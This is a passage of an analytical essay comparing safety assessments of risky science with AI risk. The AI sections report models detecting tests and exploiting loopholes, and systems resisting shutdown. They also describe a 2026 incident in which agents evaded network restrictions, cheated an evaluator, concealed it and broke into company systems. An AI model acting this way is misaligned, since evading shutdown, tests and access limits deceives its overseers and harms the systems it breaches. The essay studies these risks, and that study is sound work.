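The physics in the 1946 report was sound, but the probability later attached to it was not. Arthur Compton, who supervised the early work, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found nothing in the report from which such a number could be derived (*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, 2003). When Kent asked about the number in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off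 the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist asked him what would happen if the bacteria got out, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could consider the risks, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

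About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They had almost no data on the dangers of recombinant DNA research. They agreed to resume most of it, with stricter precautions for experiments they guessed were riskier, and to keep a few experiments off limits. The precautions included sealed laboratories and strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976, the same year Cambridge appointed its citizens' board to decide whether the guidelines were strict enough.

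The biologists wanted to do the experiments, so they had an interest in the answer. But they had also raised the alarm themselves, even though this held up some of their own work, which made them easier to believe. Some soon regretted raising it, including James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium and argued at Asilomar for ending it.

The evidence came after the NIH had issued its guidelines. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be made to cause epidemics. Two years later, government researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and gave them to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

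Recombinant DNA therefore does well on the four tests, apparently because the biologists stopped first, resumed under precautions, and loosened them as results came in. This order meant they never had to get the probability right at the start. The framework has lasted almost fifty years, but in August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing it with rules for all biological hazards that would also remove "red tape for low-risk research" (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

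### Particle accelerators

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, describes how the public alarm began with a reassurance. When people asked whether the collider could make a black hole, the physicist Frank Wilczek explained why it could not, but he also mentioned the possibility of a "strangelet", and called a disaster of that kind "not plausible". A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei and convert them, and eventually the whole Earth, into more strange matter.

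Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek and the leader of one of RHIC's own experiments, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, they would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The reviewers gave reasons to doubt each one.

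Other evidence depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist.

This argument has a gap, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so whatever it makes flies off at high speed and may break up. Two beams that meet head-on can leave their products almost at rest. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz avoided the problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually end up in new stars and blow them up, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for that to happen often. They concluded that the risk from ten years of RHIC was below 2 in 100 million. *Agencies and Science-Experiment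 Risk* (2016) points out that the three worked with CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, which could have gained from a delay at RHIC. But CERN also had a reason to want such collisions declared safe, because it planned similar ones.

Kent accepted most of the physics but criticized what the physicists said about their numbers. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so an upper limit of 2 in 100 million could not be reassuring by itself. De Rujula called the multiplication "absurd". Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had also written that it would be "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but over that period their limit would have allowed a better than even chance of destroying the Earth. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues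 had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

These were upper limits, not estimates, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. But he wanted someone to decide in advance how small a limit had to be to be acceptable. British rules on nuclear waste allowed at most about a one in a million chance per year of an accident that might kill five people. He calculated that the same standard, applied to the world's population, would require a risk below about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year.

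After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases, declined to judge what risk was acceptable, and relied on their theoretical arguments instead. This was a proper scientific correction. But Kent understood that the government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, which Brookhaven's website still offered to the public in April 2003.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, revived the fear of black holes. CERN's management commissioned a review from five physicists, four of them on its own staff. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic ray collisions with the Earth had already equalled about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. They also addressed the concern that black holes made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth, while slower ones made by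 the LHC could stay inside it. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and these stars have survived for billions of years.

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who had earlier sued over RHIC, and Luis Sancho asked a federal judge in Hawaii to stop American participation in the LHC. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid for too little of the machine to bring it under the environmental law they relied on. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because the plaintiffs had not shown a credible threat and American officials did not control the LHC. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint that year. It held that the size of a feared disaster does not excuse a claimant from explaining coherently how it could happen. That rule is sensible, but it meant that nobody cross-examined CERN's physicists under oath.

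Both machines ran for years without causing harm. The physicists were almost certainly right, officials acted on their advice, and the main reviews came before the collisions. The objectors never accepted the physicists' conclusion, and they had a fair complaint about who had reached it.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, once put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The trouble with a number like that is that people make mistakes far more often than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

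P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it does. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the risk in the report, and 99.9% of it comes from the second term. Making the report's own number smaller would change almost nothing. The correction matters much less when the argument itself implies a larger risk, as the same two assumptions show.

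| Risk if the argument is sound | Total risk | Share from a flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 | 0.001% |

Records of past mistakes can give a rough value for P(not A), the chance that an argument is flawed. One study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the best ones do. Hospital staff get a dose wrong in about 1 or 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. The strangelet calculation by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of error overall, which is far larger than the risk they were trying to exclude.

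The closest comparison is with other safety assessments of hazardous experiments, and their record is worse. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 2005, five years after the RHIC particle collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety review. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected analysis still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Given these errors, 1 in 1,000 now looks like too low an estimate of the chance that such a review is flawed.

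No similar record exists for P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, and the formula is open to abuse here because a flawed proof of safety does not make the danger real. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that the assumptions needed to defeat the evidence from the Moon would not make strangelets easier to produce. Ord and colleagues showed that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume so without further argument. That criticism seems too severe for the LHC, because a disaster would still have required several unlikely pieces of physics to be true together, though this is a judgment rather than a measured probability.

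A better response is to add a second, independent argument. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The case against dangerous black holes at the LHC had this structure. Theory predicts that black holes made there would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have stopped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, any dangerous ones made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that still exist. Ord and colleagues also recommended having a "red" team argue for the danger against a "blue" team assessing it. Kent had proposed much the same in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, because ordinary scientific habits lead researchers to ignore any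 idea with a 1% chance of being right.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. H5N1 kills about half the people known to have caught it, and critics feared that an escape of the altered virus could start a pandemic. Supporters thought the work would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature. Bird flu researchers voluntarily stopped for about a year, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, but unlike the biologists of 1974, they did not use the pause to agree on rules.

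Estimates of the risk differed by a factor of at least three million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year of such work. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the two experiments, replied that he would expect a pandemic from his own work less than once in 33 billion years. He reached this figure by multiplying the small chances that each of several safeguards would fail. As with the Reactor Safety Study, the result is unreliable if safeguards can fail together, so the formula of Ord and colleagues applies to it.

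In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other germs at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new research of this kind on influenza and two coronaviruses. It paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for a roughly 1,000-page study of the risks and benefits. Gryphon compared altered viruses with natural ones and found that only a small part of the research would add much risk. Lipsitch and Fouchier were arguing about how often an accident would start an outbreak, but Gryphon could not say, because laboratories did not keep good enough records of human error.

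The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms control researchers, found its principles reasonable but wanted the review process strengthened. The Covid-19 pandemic then made the dispute political, since some people believe the virus came from a laboratory. An advisory board proposed broader rules (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023), and the White House issued a version of them in May 2024. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend research that might be dangerous and called for a new policy. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects were still suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

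In July 2026 the new policy replaced the one from 2024 (United States Government, 2026). It bans federal money for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily or resists treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. A single independent body will take over the review of doubtful projects from the agencies that fund them. Privately funded work is mostly exempt for now. Agencies have until January 2027 to explain how they will apply the policy.

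The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter control for years, thought officials could apply the wording in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

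The government has acted several times in fifteen years, but neither side is satisfied. Nobody can say whose estimate was closer, and the most important piece of evidence will stay in dispute unless scientists agree on where Covid-19 came from.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism could cause an unprecedented disaster. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules and might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally limit bacterial populations could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

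Several of the 38 had hoped to create mirror cells themselves but gave up the idea. As at Asilomar, this made the warning more credible. But biologists could test their fears about recombinant DNA on mice, whereas testing a mirror bacterium would mean making one. The evidence is therefore indirect, drawn from what biologists know about immunity and from experiments with single mirror molecules.

According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), mirror organisms were still hypothetical in July 2026, and the 38 scientists had thought them at least a decade away. The American policy of that month bars funding for certain outcomes, including the creation of a mirror organism. By September no government had passed a law against the research, Huxiu reported, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage. Few of them defend making a whole organism, but it is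 harder to decide where research should stop, because mirror molecules could be useful as medicines and some of the tools for producing them would also help in making a mirror cell.

Of these warnings, the one about mirror bacteria came earliest relative to the danger, and it has so far been the easiest to follow because no company depends on the bacteria.

### What could take the place of cosmic rays for AI?

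The dispute over AI resembles these cases in some ways. The people who know most about the technology usually have a stake in it. The worst outcome would be irreversible, so nobody could learn from a first failure. As with the atomic bomb, developers fear that a rival will succeed first.

Practically every specialist thought the colliders were safe, whereas AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this difference to answer the familiar objection that anyone who takes tiny chances of enormous disasters seriously would have to forbid almost everything. It argues that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny".

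For the same reason, the formula for flawed arguments has a limited effect on the AI debate. Allowing for a mistake adds little to a risk estimate of 20%, but it may add more to an estimate of 0.1%. If someone with the lower estimate allows a 10% chance that their reasoning is wrong, and thinks the risk would be 5% in that case, the total comes to about 0.6%. But a good forecaster should have included such doubts already, so adding them again would count them twice. The formula is most useful for challenging a calculation, such as a company's argument that a particular model poses a negligible risk because several safeguards would all have to fail.

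AI also lacks an equivalent of the physicists' list of conditions. Jaffe and colleagues could list what would have to be true for a strangelet to destroy the Earth, then check each condition against a well-tested theory. No theory predicts an AI system's goals or capabilities from a description of its training.

The physicists' best evidence was that collisions at higher energies than any collider reaches had already happened many times in nature, in places where a disaster would be visible. There is no known equivalent for AI, though there are a few candidates.

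One comparison is the arrival of human beings among less intelligent species, which the concerned group in the 2023 study cited. It is a single case, and it suggests danger. Large companies and states are a more comforting comparison, because people have kept some control over most of them even though they can do things no individual can. But they consist of people, who need food, can refuse orders and think at human speed.

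Astronomers have seen no signs of AI spreading between the stars, which they might expect to see if civilisations often built AI that escaped. This is weaker evidence than the Moon's, because nobody knows how many civilisations there have been, and an AI could destroy its makers without spreading. Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies here too, because a civilisation that a spreading AI had already reached would probably not be around to look.

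The most practical candidate is the record of AI systems already in use. More than a billion people use them and they have not caused a catastrophe, which is good evidence about those systems in those uses. But like the record of earlier, weaker accelerators, it is weaker evidence about more powerful successors. The cosmic-ray argument was strong because it relied on natural collisions more energetic than the LHC's. Inferring that future AI systems will be safe from the record of current ones would be similar to the mistake NASA's managers made when they took each safe return of the space shuttle as proof that the next flight would be safe.

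Recombinant DNA is therefore a better model for AI than the colliders. The biologists had no natural experiment either, so they ran their own experiments under containment and relaxed the rules as the results came in. AI developers can also test a system in isolation before giving it more freedom. But the researchers of 1979 could give mice the same bacteria people feared and see whether the mice fell ill. An AI company that tests this year's model learns about next year's only if the two behave alike, and a system capable of escaping control might not stay contained during the test.

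## What have scientific panels on AI settled so far?

Governments now have two international groups of scientists that review the evidence on AI, much as the IPCC does for climate, without running their own experiments.

The older project is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. Two short updates to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out later that year, and the second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

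The UN General Assembly created the other group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in August 2025. Its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa. The members first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before governments gathered in Geneva to discuss AI.

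| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Writers | A chair and a team of more than 30 | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Support | Commissioned by the British government, whose AI Security Institute helps run it | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
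| Review | Outside specialists, nominees of over 30 countries and organisations, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Discussion among the members, with wider consultation to follow |
| Dissent | The chair has final responsibility, and contributors need not share the views in the text | "Broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point |

The International AI Safety Report has British support, according to the Office of its Chair. Both the report and the UN's AI panel avoid recommending policies, and neither needs governments to approve its text line by line, as the IPCC does for its summaries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the resolution creating the UN panel did not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure, because governments could not agree. The IPCC's member states decide such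 rules together. The UN panel's scientists are therefore freer than the IPCC's, but governments can disown their findings more easily.

China was among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, was not. China and the United States each have two members on the UN panel.

The two assessments also overlap a good deal. Besides Bengio, the UN panel includes Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report repeatedly. A government should therefore give agreement between the two much less weight than agreement between two independent opinions.

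### Loss of control

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report described loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario. It reported that experts broadly agreed existing systems could not cause it, but disagreed widely about how likely it was within the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

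A year later, Bengio and colleagues no longer called the scenario hypothetical in their summary, but they still judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. The main new evidence was that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities learns little if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the behaviour of current systems would develop into a loss of control in more capable ones.

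The UN panel sounded more worried in July. It wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give those systems more freedom to act. In laboratory experiments, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. But the panel gave no probability either, so a reader can't tell whether its members thought the danger was greater than Bengio's other team did or just described it in stronger words.

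### Catastrophic misuse

Bengio and colleagues reported in February that several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This is weaker than a finding that the models would help. The report also said it was hard to judge how much practical obstacles still hold back someone who has the instructions.

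The UN panel could not draw confident conclusions about AI's role in deliberate pandemics. It thought AI was lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the size of the danger and the conditions under which it could lead to such a pandemic were poorly understood. Its mandate excludes military uses, so it did not assess how a state's weapons programme might use AI.

Both groups had firmer evidence on computer attacks. Bengio and colleagues reported that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had found 77% of the weaknesses in real software during a competition, and that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. By July, the UN panel had added that Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The best score on a standard test of reproducing known flaws had risen from 22.6% to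 83.1% in a year. Defenders can use the same skill to repair software, and neither group claimed to know whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of deciding when to act, since AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for proof may act too late to prevent harm. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in 1980, when he argued that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects.

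The dilemma is real, but what an official should do depends on how much harm would come from acting too early or too late. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents costs little and produces evidence, so a government can reasonably do it early. A ban on training larger models would be far more expensive if the danger turned out to be small. Leaded petrol is a warning about acting too late, since the 1926 committee asked for further study while sales went ahead. The UN panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggested, among other remedies, continuous monitoring of AI systems after release.

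### The breach of Hugging Face

The first short report on a single subject from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dealt with an incident that had ended only weeks before. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN's summary of the report, describes how the agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

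The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by the testing organisation METR, and wider research. It treated the incident as evidence of "misalignment", in which a system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended, and explained how training can cause misalignment. Developers reward a system for scoring well on tasks. The system may learn to score well by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking, or by interfering with the scoring itself, which they call reward tampering.

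*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, reports that Bengio named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel inferred that greater ability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal what it is doing. It also held that stopping these agents did not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

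The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable, which avoids the mistake NASA's managers made about the shuttle. But a single incident can show only that such behaviour is possible. To learn how common it is, researchers would need to know how many similar tests ended without trouble.

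The two assessments also define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that control is lost only when there is no clear way to regain it. Under the UN panel's brief, it is enough that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The events at OpenAI clearly do not meet the February definition, because people stopped the agents. Whether they meet the UN definition depends on how strictly one reads "reliably". Two experts could therefore agree on what happened over the summer and still disagree about whether anyone had lost control.

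### Complaints about independence and dissent

A week after the UN panel's preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden questioned how the panel had reached its conclusions (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not hostile to the idea.

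One complaint was that the panel had played down disagreement, although its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. The complaint is fair about the preliminary report's treatment of loss of control, but its treatment of economics is much better. The report gives economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with collapsing wages. It also cites a survey in which most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI, and little was about how fast AI would advance. It could have presented the forecasts of sceptics and worried experts on loss of control in the same way.

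Tucker and colleagues also objected that the UN panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests. Some members come from the private sector, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. The critics said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They wanted itemised declarations like those of the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' interests in a searchable database, and a standing committee that could exclude members with conflicts.

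Their third complaint was that the panel relied on AI companies and people close to them for many of its claims about what AI can do, even though it had warned that these companies largely design the tests of their own products. This is a fair criticism of the passage on computer attacks, which relies heavily on Anthropic's account of its own model. It is less fair as a criticism of the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, because that estimate comes from METR, which does not develop the models. The critics called such evidence "developer-adjacent".

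The critics were less convincing when they said the panel had put catastrophic risk ahead of everyday harms. Most of the preliminary report covers subjects such as jobs, languages, children and human rights, and its summary of current risks begins with sexual abuse images. But they were right that the report did not explain how the members had chosen their priorities.

The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the UN panel's definition of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, which traces how official definitions have gradually left people out. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", but it removed "human-defined" in 2023. The UN panel mentions neither objectives nor designers, and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this wording draws attention away from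 the companies that decide what to build.

He has a point about the verbs, which make a commercial product sound like an animal. But the 2019 wording says humans set the goals, so restoring it would prejudge the disputed question of whether training can give a system goals that nobody chose.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, made a similar argument about the September brief. They argued that harmful shortcuts were to be expected, rather than a failure of OpenAI's system, because its makers had given agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules. They wanted governments to hold the company liable, which governments could do without settling whether AI might cause a catastrophe. They also objected to the panel's habit of describing the agents' written reasoning in psychological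 terms, such as saying that agents had "willingly" risked getting no reward for the good of the group.

The two explanations are compatible. The panel said in its press release that the immediate lesson was a neglect of basic cybersecurity, and an agent that takes harmful shortcuts under pressure is a good example of what researchers call misalignment. The disagreement is about the remedy. Liability and ordinary security would probably be enough if carelessness was the whole problem, but if training tends to produce such behaviour, a careful company could have the same problem with a more capable system.

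The panel does not appear to have answered these critics point by point, but its September press release did address one question they raised in July, whether governments could filter its findings. It stated that the UN neither reviews nor approves them. The brief was also more open about disagreement. As Tucker and colleagues quote it, some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, others think such outcomes highly unlikely, and "no reliable estimate" exists. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

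### A survey of 272 experts

Neither assessment gives the number of experts who hold each view. MIT's survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did quantify the opinions of 272 specialists from universities, companies, governments and AI safety institutes. It used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and usually anonymously. The organisers send back a summary of everyone's answers, often with reasons, and the experts may then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for a prominent one to dominate, but there is a risk that they move towards the average answer simply to match the group.

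The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI with dangerous capabilities. For each, they assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With affordable precautions, they still gave every risk more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and five stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and the concentration of power.

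For the MIT result, "catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm that is hard to quantify, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. A single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. The 2022 forecasting tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The MIT result is therefore weak evidence about extinction, and quoting it without the definition will mislead people.

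The numbers are also hard to take at face value together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would become catastrophic by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks overlap, so the right total is probably lower, but it is doubtful that most respondents thought a catastrophe was anywhere near that likely. People who judge 24 risks one at a time may never check what their answers add up to. The published figures are also averages, which a worried minority can raise substantially. If four-fifths of the experts put a risk at 3% and the rest at 40%, the average is 10.4%.

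MIT argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That is true of a nuclear plant or an airliner, where engineers can support the estimate with failure data. An opinion survey with a broad definition is much weaker evidence, but it is a good reason to look more closely at the risks near the top of the list.

### Results so far

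It is too early to say whether the assessments' predictions were right. Nothing since February has contradicted the judgment that existing systems could not permanently escape human control. Most of the other findings describe what AI systems have already done or what nobody knows yet, so later events are fairly unlikely to prove them wrong.

Neither group ruled on how likely an AI catastrophe is, the question that divides the experts, so nobody has had to concede. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% could both agree with the UN panel's statement that no reliable estimate exists. The critics mostly disputed emphasis, independence and remedies. It is also hard to name a government decision that either group changed. California's law on catastrophic risk, for instance, followed the advice of the state's own working group.

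Both panels have worked quickly. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report within about three months of its first meeting and published its brief on the breach within three months of the events, while the commission on Three Mile Island took six months. But their descriptions of AI go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By July, the UN panel expected agents to soon manage tasks that take days or weeks. Its next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. If the length of tasks agents can manage keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow roughly three- to sixfold between the panel's two reports.

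Measuring whether experts are converging requires asking them the same question at least twice, and neither group has published such a poll of its members. Both now accept that models can sometimes recognise a test, but this is agreement between two texts that share some contributors. MIT found the strongest consensus on which parts of the economy are most exposed to AI risks (national security and information) and which are least exposed (hotels and restaurants). The forecasting studies of 2022 and 2023 are still the best measurements of whether experts change their minds about the likelihood of losing control, and they found almost no convergence.

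## What evidence about AI would a venue need, and who holds it?

The two international panels worked mainly from published research and what companies chose to disclose. AI companies keep much of the other evidence in their own files, as Babcock & Wilcox kept the memo about the stuck valve before Three Mile Island. Neither panel has the subpoena power that the Kemeny commission had.

| Evidence | What it could show | What outsiders can see |
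|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Whether a model could do something dangerous | Company summaries. Anyone can test a released model, but usually with its safeguards on |
| Records of misbehaviour | How often models deceive people or break rules during training and use | What the company publishes, and more for evaluators it invites |
| Incident reports | What has already gone wrong | Voluntary disclosures. California receives some reports in confidence |
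| Safeguards | Whether the company would notice and stop a misbehaving model | The safeguards on public products, but rarely the monitoring inside the company |
| Internal models | What the most advanced systems can already do | Almost nothing, except for invited evaluators |

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. The finished model may also recognise that it is being tested.

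### The terms of access in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same for his company. Evaluators who work inside a company with this access are called embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and have weaker rights to publish. METR's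 long-standing policy is to take no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

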